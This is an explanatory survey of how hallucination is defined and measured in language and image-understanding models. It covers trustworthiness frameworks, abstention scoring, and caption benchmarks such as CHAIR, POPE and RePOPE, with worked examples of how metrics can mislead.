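# Hallucination in trustworthiness evaluation of multimodal and image-understanding models

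## What hallucination means and what a trustworthiness framework does

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible output that its reference does not support. The reference may be known facts, a document or image the user supplied, or the user's prompt. Examples include a chatbot citing a court case that never took place and an image-describing model mentioning a dog in a photograph of an empty street.

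A trustworthiness framework divides a model's reliability and social effects into categories, such as truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy, and assigns tests to each. Some frameworks place hallucination under truthfulness, and others give it its own category. Hallucination is harder to categorize in multimodal models, which take in or produce more than one modality (a kind of input or output, such as text, image, audio or video). This is because the output may have to match a picture, or may itself be a picture.

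### How models read and make pictures

An image-to-text model takes an image, usually with a question, and answers in text. Its core is normally a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. This program works on numbers that stand for words, so the image must be converted into a similar form. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. A visual encoder, a network already trained on images, turns the image into numerical features, and a connecting component converts those features into input the language model accepts. The language model receives this input together with the user's question and writes its answer word by word.

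Developers typically train the connecting component first, on pictures and captions from the web, and leave the encoder and the language model unchanged. They then train the system on instructions and answers about images. A few models have no separate encoder. Fuyu-8B, for instance, applies one simple mathematical transformation to small patches of the raw image and feeds the results into the language model.

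The language model has learned which things usually go together, and this can lead it to describe an image incorrectly. Park, Kim and Kim (2025) give an example in *HalLoc*, a dataset for locating hallucinated words. Given an image with a lemon and an eggplant, a model may call the lemon purple because the link between "purple" and "eggplant" is so strong.

A text-to-image model does the opposite and makes an image from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, one of the best known, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. The output has to match the prompt. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination the same way for both directions, as any inconsistency between the generated content and either the input or established world knowledge.

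### From a wanted technique to an error

Researchers in computer vision first used "hallucination" for something they were trying to achieve. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, worked towards a network that would receive a noisy fingerprint and return a clean one. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, wanted to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance pictures. Their program could enlarge faces from 12 by 16 pixels, barely detectable as faces, to 96 by 128. For each part of the small image, it found the closest match among images of the same part of the face in training photographs, and copied from that match how brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Then it computed a large image that fitted both this borrowed detail and the small original. Baker and Kanade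 wrote that the added pixels were "in effect, hallucinated".

The method outperformed ordinary enlargement only on faces, and did worse on a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes. Baker and Kanade acknowledged that it added no new information, but thought it useful to people because someone trying to recognise the face would be much more confident after seeing the enlarged version. This is close to the present-day complaint about hallucination, that convincing detail filled in from what is typical makes people more confident than the evidence allows.

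Translation research gave the word "hallucination" its negative sense. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". In work on image captions and object detection, the word also became negative and came to mean objects that are not in the picture. Accounts of its origin disagree. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, credit Baker and Kanade with the first use, while Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the original notion to translation. Mjolsness's thesis predates both Baker and Kanade's work and the translation research.

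*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gave a more exact definition for summarisation, in which a summary contains a hallucination if the source document does not support every part of it. Trained annotators compared 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, some written by journalists and others by four automatic systems of the time, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries.

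The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 spread the word "hallucination" to medicine, law and the press, and its meaning loosened further. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched fourteen databases for papers up to October 2023 and found 333 definitions, with no consistent one among them. They also report objections from psychiatry that these systems have no senses to misperceive with and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of mental illness. Proposed replacements include "confabulation" and "fabrication".

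### Factuality and faithfulness

These definitions use two standards. Factuality is agreement with facts about the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the input an output is supposed to reflect, such as a document, image or prompt.

A summary can be true but unfaithful to its source. One article that Maynez and colleagues used was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A system's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article never gave the year, so the detail counted as a hallucination. A faithful summary can also be false, for example when it accurately repeats a mistake in its source. Maynez and colleagues separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the source lacks. They were willing to accept true additions that made a summary better, but over 90% of the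 extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

Ji and colleagues treated faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. That works for a summary or a translation, which can always be compared with a source, but less well for a chatbot that answers a question from what it learned in training. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides hallucination into two main branches, factuality and faithfulness. The factuality branch includes contradictions of known fact, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone, and pure inventions, such as a "Parisian tiger" that the building of the Eiffel Tower drove to extinction. The faithfulness branch is surprisingly wide. It includes answering a question that the model was supposed to translate, and even self-contradictions that many people would call arithmetic errors, such as reaching 2x = 8 and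 concluding that x = 3.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this split, although *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several overlapping schemes in the literature and calls for a common one. In the trustworthiness literature, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), which presents the TrustGen framework, describes the language-model sense of "hallucination" as broader than the older senses and less tied to any particular task.

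Liu and colleagues argue that a definition of hallucination has to name the reference that outputs are checked against. Suppose a user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what counts as true, which part of that the model can access, and which source takes priority when two conflict. An output then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. A claim that cannot be settled from the reference is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination.

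Maynez and colleagues count anything the source does not support as a hallucination, whereas Liu and colleagues count only what is false, so the two rules can give different totals for the same summary. A reader who does not know which rule was used, and what reference the output was checked against, cannot tell what a claimed 40% reduction in hallucinations means.

### Four errors about one kitchen

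Images add finer distinctions. For example, a user might give an image-to-text model a photograph of a kitchen and ask it to describe the scene and add something about the maker of the kettle. The kettle is red, stands to the left of the sink, and has the maker's name visible on it. There is no toaster in the kitchen.

| What the model writes | Kind of error | What shows it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
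| There is a toaster on the counter. | Object hallucination: an invented object | The photograph |
| The kettle is blue. | Attribute hallucination: a wrong property of a real object | The photograph |
| The kettle is to the right of the sink. | Relation hallucination: a wrong link between objects | The photograph |
| The company that made the kettle dates from 1890. (It does not.) | Factuality error | Records about the company |

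The toaster, the blue kettle and the misplaced kettle are all failures of faithfulness. The founding date is a different kind of error because it can't be checked against the photograph, so a test that compares answers only with images will miss it.

The boundaries between the three visual kinds of hallucination are not always obvious. Park and colleagues count a nonexistent "chrome toaster" as one object hallucination, without adding an attribute hallucination for "chrome". If a model miscounts the kettles in an image, Bai and colleagues class the error as one of attribute, while Chen and colleagues class it as one of object. Labels for spatial errors also vary. Two tests that report a rate of "attribute hallucination" can therefore measure somewhat different things.

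A description that omits the kettle is also poor, but it seldom counts as hallucination. Bai and colleagues recognise missing objects as a failure, and explain that studies focus on false statements partly because people notice omissions less. This focus lets a model do better on some hallucination tests by describing less.

The same three visual errors occur when a text-to-image model receives the prompt "a kitchen with a red kettle to the left of the sink and no toaster". But the prompt gives us less to check the output against than the photograph does. If it didn't mention toasters, a toaster in the picture would be hard to call a mistake, since any picture of a kitchen must contain things the prompt doesn't mention. Generated images can also contain factual errors. Chen and colleagues show a model producing a mountain landscape from a prompt that should have led to the pyramids.

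### From category to task to score

A framework turns concerns like these into numbers. It starts with a category, such as truthfulness, and assigns tasks to it. One task might be to show a model 1,000 photographs of kitchens and ask whether each one contains a toaster. A score then summarises the answers. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Averaging the scores of all the tasks in a category gives a category score, and some frameworks also rank models by it.

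Accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. Park and colleagues asked vision-language (image-to-text) models yes-or-no questions for which "yes" was the right answer exactly half the time. The questions involved things that often occur together. When asked about the scene, such as the weather or the location, the models answered "yes" about 80% of the time and were only 33% to 35% accurate, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. According to Bai and colleagues, a likely reason for such a bias towards "yes" is that training data contain few examples in which the right response is to reject what the question assumes.

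A computer can easily mark a yes or no answer. A free description of the kitchen is harder to mark, so many tests use a judge model, which grades another model's output. Some judges give the whole response a single mark, and others break it into separate claims and check each one against the image. The judge can make mistakes, which make the score less accurate. When Park and colleagues collected wrong answers from two models for their dataset, they accepted an answer as hallucinated only if three stronger models agreed that the image did not support it. Two of those three were larger versions of the models being tested, so they could have missed some hallucinations because of weaknesses that both sizes shared.

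The category a framework puts a failure in determines which tests people write for it. If its designers think of truthfulness as knowledge of facts, they will write quiz questions, which may cover the kettle's maker but never the toaster. The category can also change what the failure is. Ji and colleagues count it as hallucination when a language model reproduces a private phone number from its training data, because the number is not in the input. A trustworthiness framework would more naturally treat this as a privacy failure and test whether the number is real, which is almost the reverse of testing whether the model made something up.

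Averaging task scores can also hide hallucination. Suppose truthfulness consists of four tasks, one of which is the toaster test. One model scores 50% on toasters and 90% on each of the other three tasks, and a second scores 80% on all four. Both average 80% for truthfulness, so someone who sees only the category scores cannot tell that the first model is wrong about toasters half the time. If hallucination had its own category, the published results would show 50% for the first model and 80% for the second.

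## Text models: hallucination under truthfulness

Two early frameworks for language models treated hallucination differently. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, none of which was hallucination or truthfulness: toxicity, stereotype bias, fairness, privacy, machine ethics and three kinds of robustness.

DecodingTrust counts invented answers against a model's robustness, under two of its robustness perspectives, but has no category score for how often a model hallucinates. In one test, the researchers altered texts to mislead the models and counted how often a model refused to answer or gave a nonexistent answer, as a sign of how well it still followed instructions. In another, they asked about events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 here because it would answer "I do not know" instead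 of making something up.

*How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?* (2023) covers six of DecodingTrust's aspects and adds hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false or unsupported view). MMDT, the multimodal successor to DecodingTrust, later made hallucination a separate category.

### TrustLLM's four parts of truthfulness

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *TrustLLM*, treat hallucination as one of four parts of truthfulness, which they define as "the accurate representation of information, facts, and results" by an AI system. Their framework has eight dimensions, and they tested 16 models on six of them (truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics). They left out transparency and accountability, which they considered too difficult to benchmark.

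| Part of truthfulness | What the model had to do | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Answer questions from memory, or check a claim against supplied evidence | GPT-4 answered 40% of one set of questions about Wikipedia articles correctly from memory |
| Hallucination | Pick the true option, or judge whether a given text contains a hallucination | GPT-4 scored 84% on multiple choice and 15% on dialogue |
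| Sycophancy | Among other things, keep the same opinion when the user states the opposite preference | ChatGPT changed its opinion in 26% of cases, Llama2-7b in 59% |
| Adversarial factuality | Correct a false statement in the user's question | GPT-4 corrected 81%, Oasst-12b 22% |

A typical question in the last part begins "As we know, the Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" and then asks how deep the Atlantic is. A good answer points out that the Pacific is larger.

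TrustLLM describes hallucinations as responses that sound credible but are untrue, such as a confident weather forecast for a city that does not exist. It also says that hallucination arises when a model generates information that is absent from its training data or not accurately inferred from that data. A popular myth that a model repeats from its training data fits the first description but not the second, because the myth was in the data.

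TrustLLM tested for hallucination with four tasks, only one of which was multiple choice. That task used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs, and the model had to choose the one correct answer from four or five. The other three tasks used the HaluEval dataset. The model received an answer, a reply in a conversation or a summary, and had to judge whether it contained a hallucination. One of the replies wrongly names Steven Spielberg as the director of *The Dark Knight*. Later work sometimes simplifies this design, as when *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes the test as detecting hallucinated responses in multiple-choice scenarios.

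In all four tasks, the model assessed text from another source. Huang and colleagues take high accuracy to mean that a model is less likely to hallucinate, but recognising a false statement and avoiding one while writing are different skills. The misinformation part is closer to the everyday meaning of hallucination. One question there is how long EU law has recognised legal certainty as a general principle (since the 1960s). A model that invents a date loses marks for misinformation, but its hallucination score doesn't change.

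The results give another reason for caution. GPT-4 had the best scores on multiple choice (84%) and summaries (76%), but scored only 32% on answers and 15% on dialogue. Random guessing would score about 50%, so an inability to tell the difference can't by itself explain a score of 15%. Either GPT-4 must have leaned towards the wrong verdict, or the scoring must have missed some of its correct ones. Huang and colleagues think the gap between tasks probably comes from sensitivity to how the prompt is worded. No model scored above 50% on dialogue. All the models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

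Later work has kept hallucination in text under truthfulness. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* puts it there together with sycophancy and honesty. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test for healthcare, also puts it there, and so does *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which covers models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The survey adds that these models give more structured and persuasive answers, so users may find a hallucination harder to notice.

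### Separating hallucination from factuality

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue that hallucination and factuality are different problems and need different tests. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input, whether or not it is true.

Bang and colleagues call an answer a hallucination when it is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input, even if the answer is true. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and in late 2024 a user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If the model describes the Tokyo games of 2021, the answer is wrong because it is out of date, but it is not a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. Now suppose the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according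 to the document. If the model answers "Paris", the answer is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

The second answer, "Paris", fits poorly in a framework that classifies hallucination under truthfulness. It accurately represents the facts, as TrustLLM's definition of truthfulness requires, but it is unfaithful to the input.

Bang and colleagues keep the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine them for language models. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, as in the Paris example. An extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it. For example, a model hallucinates extrinsically if a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and the model praises its unusual collection of novels.

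The distinction matters partly because the remedies differ. Abstention (declining to answer, or saying that the needed information is missing) prevents hallucinations but doesn't add to the model's knowledge. Giving the model newer documents can correct its facts, but the model may still misreport them.

HalluLens has three new tasks for extrinsic hallucination. The first asks short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, the second asks for longer texts on Wikipedia topics, and the third asks about things that do not exist. The software generates new questions for each evaluation, so developers can't train a model on the answers. Bang and colleagues also criticise TruthfulQA, the source of TrustLLM's multiple-choice task. They argue that it measures factuality, that it contains some wrong reference answers, and that it has lost much of its value because models have trained on it.

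The weakness of this definition is that outsiders seldom know what is in a model's training data. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, agree with the definition but object that a model may have learned something different from another source, so an answer that contradicts Wikipedia could still match the training data. Some later work has nevertheless adopted the distinction. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses it with all three HalluLens tasks and a separate dataset for intrinsic hallucination.

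### Why models guess

Models could prevent hallucinations by abstaining more often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute their failure to do so to both how models learn and how people test them. They asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile if we label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

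rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors when sorting − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at that threshold. Standard pretraining tends to make δ small, and V/E is also small for birthdays, since every person has 364 wrong ones, so the bound depends mainly on the sorting errors. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can't sort the right date from the wrong ones, and it will make errors when it writes.

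If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has just been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle teach a language model to abstain in the same way, and they attribute its failure to do so to how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that thinks its best guess has a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it does better by guessing. Of ten popular tests they looked at, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model that marks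 on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

How much this matters in practice depends on how hard developers work to raise their scores on such tests, which we can't learn from the mathematics. But the effect on a comparison between two models is easy to calculate.

### The arithmetic of abstention

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

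p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

points from answering, which is more than 0 exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and for 90% it is 9. A threshold of 0 brings back ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

Suppose two models each receive 100 questions. Model A gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 50. Model B never abstains and gets 60 right and 40 wrong.

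| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45% | 60% |
| Points at a threshold of 50% | 40 | 20 |
| Points at a threshold of 75% | 30 | −60 |
| Points at a threshold of 90% | 0 | −300 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 5/50 = 10% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 5/55 = 9% | 40/40 = 100% |

B does better on accuracy, but A does better on every other row. With these answers, A scores higher at any threshold above 30%. A real model might answer differently if the prompt stated the penalty, and Kalai and colleagues want it to. They recommend stating the threshold in the instructions of existing tests, such as coding tests, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence alongside all the tests that reward guessing.

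The last row of the table gives the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails. A model with 99 right answers and 1 wrong one would have a rate of 1/1, or 100%, the same as B. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%.

### AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the measure in that last row, which it calls the "hallucination rate", in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*. Like Kalai and colleagues, they hold accuracy-based evaluation partly responsible for unreliable facts. Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate, the test has a net score from −100 to 100, which adds points for right answers, subtracts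 them for wrong ones and ignores abstentions. A model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0, which corresponds to the 50% threshold above. Models A and B would score 40 and 20.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had three different leaders on its three measures at the start of November 2026:

| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
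| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 70% of the 32% it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its net score implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly. The two models are much like B and A, in that Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but Gemini 4 Carbon is far more likely to abstain on those it can't answer correctly.

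Results have improved quickly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed 57% as the best accuracy and 17% as the lowest hallucination rate. Version 1.1, introduced in October, removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old version. The higher accuracy in November therefore probably understates the progress. However, a low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model has much knowledge. In June, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

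### Checking the sources in a conversation

AA-Omniscience consists of separate factual questions. People more often have a conversation, ask for explanations and want to know where the information came from. HalluHard tests this kind of use. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for a total of three turns. The model is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims.

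Outside programming, a judge model then breaks the answers into separate claims and checks whether each cited source exists, with the right details, and whether it supports the claim. The judge searches the web and reads the full text of sources, including PDF files. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues cite a claim that SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, but it stresses that the answers should not change over time.

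This standard is strict because a true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a hallucination. Citations are rare in programming, so the judge checks the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, import or function call.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, hallucinating in 30.2% of cases on average across the four subjects, compared with 60.0% without search. For GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode, search reduced the rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. On programming questions, however, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search (29.0%) than without it (25.7%). Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures describe the state of the art around the start of 2026.

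On the research questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Most of the remaining errors were therefore claims attached to a real source that does not support them. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. The judge could open them, so it checked the models' claims against texts that the models had not been able to read.

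The judge is also less reliable when checking whether a reference supports a claim. Fan and colleagues had two people label more than 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with their joint verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct, but 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed on 92.5% of the judgements about support. Small differences between models on unsupported claims may therefore reflect errors in judging.

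In conversations that required citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming conversations the rate fell over later turns, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. A single-turn test would miss both effects.

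In a separate experiment on when models abstain, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers they had made up and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure painting, enough to make a guess worthwhile, but nothing about a painting that doesn't exist. A test that only asks about nonexistent things, like the third task in HalluLens, could therefore make a model seem better at recognising the limits of its knowledge than it is.

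## Image captions: counting objects that are not there

Tests of factual knowledge need a source such as Wikipedia to stand in for what a model could have learned. Captions are simpler to check because everything they mention should be visible in one picture. CHAIR and POPE, the two tests that most shaped how hallucination in images is measured, rely on this and check only whether objects are present.

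### CHAIR: invented objects in a caption

In 2018, researchers usually scored a caption by comparing it with captions that people had written. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) showed that this method could give a higher score to a caption that mentioned an object not in the image. For a photograph of a woman talking on a phone, a caption that placed her on a nonexistent bench scored 0.87 on one standard metric, while a caption without the bench scored 0.54.

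Their alternative was CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two scores:

object score = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

sentence score = sentences with an invented object ÷ all sentences

A program looks up each word of the caption in a list of synonyms for the 80 kinds of object that annotators labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For example, "player" counts as a person, but "hot dog" does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in the annotators' labels or in the captions people wrote for the same photograph. Using only one of these sources made too many correct captions look wrong. People call a coffee table a "table", but the labels cover only dining tables, and human captions leave out many objects that the labels include.

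Suppose the kitchen photograph from earlier, which has a red kettle and no toaster, also shows a bowl and a cup. A model writes: "A bowl and a cup stand next to the sink. Behind them is a toaster." One of the four objects it mentions is invented, so the object score is 1/4, or 25%. One of the two sentences contains the invented object, so the sentence score is 1/2, or 50%.

Later papers often count whole captions instead of sentences. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) counts a caption as hallucinated if it contains at least one invented object, so this caption would score 1/1, or 100%. The difference hardly mattered in 2018, when a caption was usually one sentence of about nine words. It matters more in *Not Blind but Silenced*, where the captions are detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

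On the main test set, the 2018 models hallucinated an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. For nearly all of them, the most common hallucinated object was a dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top". Training a model directly to improve one of the standard caption scores frequently made it hallucinate more.

### POPE: one question per object

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied CHAIR to newer models and found that the scores depended on the wording of the prompt. When they requested "a short caption", 10.5% of the objects LLaVA mentioned were not in the image. When they requested "a brief description", the captions were about 40% longer and the figure rose to 18.8%. The change also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT.

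In POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a model answers questions about one object at a time, such as "Is there a toaster in the image?" The usual version has 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in three different ways, which gives three sets of 3,000 questions.

| Set | Which absent objects it asks about | Possible choices for the kitchen |
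|---|---|---|
| Random | Any of the absent kinds | Giraffe, skis, umbrella |
| Popular | The absent kinds that are most common in the whole collection | Person, chair, car |
| Adversarial | The absent kinds that most often accompany the objects in the photograph | Toaster, microwave, refrigerator |

The popular and adversarial sets are meant to be harder. Li and colleagues had examined captions from four models and found that about half of the invented objects were among the ten most common kinds of object in MSCOCO.

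POPE reports several measures besides accuracy. The yes-rate is the share of "yes" answers. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of present objects for which the model says "yes". The main measure, F1, combines the last two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here is how three imaginary models would score on the six adversarial questions about the kitchen, where the bowl, the cup and the sink are present:

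| Behaviour | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly reports a toaster | 83% | 75% | 100% | 86% | 67% |
| Overlooks the cup | 83% | 100% | 67% | 80% | 33% |
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The first two models are equally accurate, but F1 ranks the first one higher even though only that one hallucinates. Precision and the share of absent objects reported as present are therefore better measures of how often a model hallucinates objects.

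In 2023, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to practically every question, and LLaVA did so at least 95% of the time. InstructBLIP did best, with accuracies of 89% on the random set, 81% on the popular and 74% on the adversarial. Its captions also agreed with its answers, mentioning none of the 1,303 objects it labeled absent.

Li and colleagues argued that POPE was more stable than CHAIR. They tested LLaVA on POPE's questions in four wordings, and the model's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. This is weak evidence, because a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of about 67% whatever the wording.

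### What the two tests miss

If the caption called the kettle blue, or placed it to the right of the sink, neither test would detect the error. Li and colleagues deliberately left the attributes, positions and numbers of objects to later work. A model could also invent a kettle without penalty, because kettles are not among the 80 kinds of object.

CHAIR does not penalise omissions, on the grounds that a caption is a summary, so a caption that mentions only the sink gets a perfect score. POPE does penalise a model for overlooking an object named in a question, but its F1 score combines these errors with invented objects.

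The fixed list may be the most serious gap. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a huge collection of web images for hallucinations involving 380 kinds of object. In one version of the method, a program generates a picture that makes a model report an object that a separate object detector does not find. The program then searches for real images that resemble this picture and mislead the model in the same way. Together, the method's two versions found about 950,000 misleading images for three models. Some errors were easy to explain, such as reporting a cello in pictures of sheet music, but others were stranger, such as reporting a leopard in pictures of beads.

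Images found in this way also misled seven other models. Augustin and colleagues argue that tests limited to a small collection of images and objects, such as POPE, underestimate the problem. Given these results, a high score on POPE is little reassurance about how a model will handle unfamiliar objects and scenes. However, the number of misleading images doesn't measure how often models err in ordinary use, since the method deliberately looks for such images.

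### When the labels are wrong

POPE takes its answer key from the MSCOCO labels, some of which are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs and agree on the labels. Of the questions originally labelled "yes", 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those labelled "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people behind glass. A typical ambiguous case was whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

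The imbalance matters because a wrong "yes" label rewards a model for reporting something that isn't there. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and compared 17 models on both versions. These are four of them, with results averaged over the three sets:

| Model | F1 with old labels (rank) | F1 with new labels (rank) | Absent objects reported as present, new labels |
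|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | 13.9% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) | 5.4% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) | 3.9% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) | 2.9% |

The top model under the old labels reported about one in seven absent objects as present. The new ranking is closer to what a hallucination test should measure, but PaliGemma2-3B still ranks only fourth by F1, even though it had the lowest rate of false "yes" answers of all 17 models.

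### Reliability and validity

*Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checked whether hallucination tests give consistent results and measure what they are supposed to, as psychologists have long done with their own tests. It used 20 versions of nine open models to examine POPE and several other tests, including the captioning part of AMBER, which uses a CHAIR score.

| Check | POPE | AMBER captions, scored with CHAIR |
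|---|---|---|
| Correlation when the test is repeated | 0.9996 | 0.9378 |
| Correlation when the test is reworded | 0.3563 | 0.5333 |
| Share of sampled items that are valid | 84% | 74% |
| Correlation with human judgements of the answers | 0.9634 | 0.8774 |

A correlation of 1 means the models' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no such relation. For both tests, the correlation was nearly perfect or very good when the test was repeated, but much worse when it was reworded.

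Yan and colleagues negated POPE's questions, so that the right answer switched between "yes" and "no". Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 50%, and its yes-rate fell from 33% to 2%. Its bias toward answering "no" had looked like accurate object recognition in the original test. Some of the drop may also come from small models' trouble with negation, so the correlation of 0.3563 probably understates how reliable POPE would be under milder changes of wording.

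Caption length was a problem when measuring how often models invent objects. When Yan and colleagues changed the prompt from "Describe the image" to "Provide a description of the image", the average caption from one version of InstructBLIP shrank from 81 words to 11, and the share of invented objects fell from 8.5% to 3.1%.

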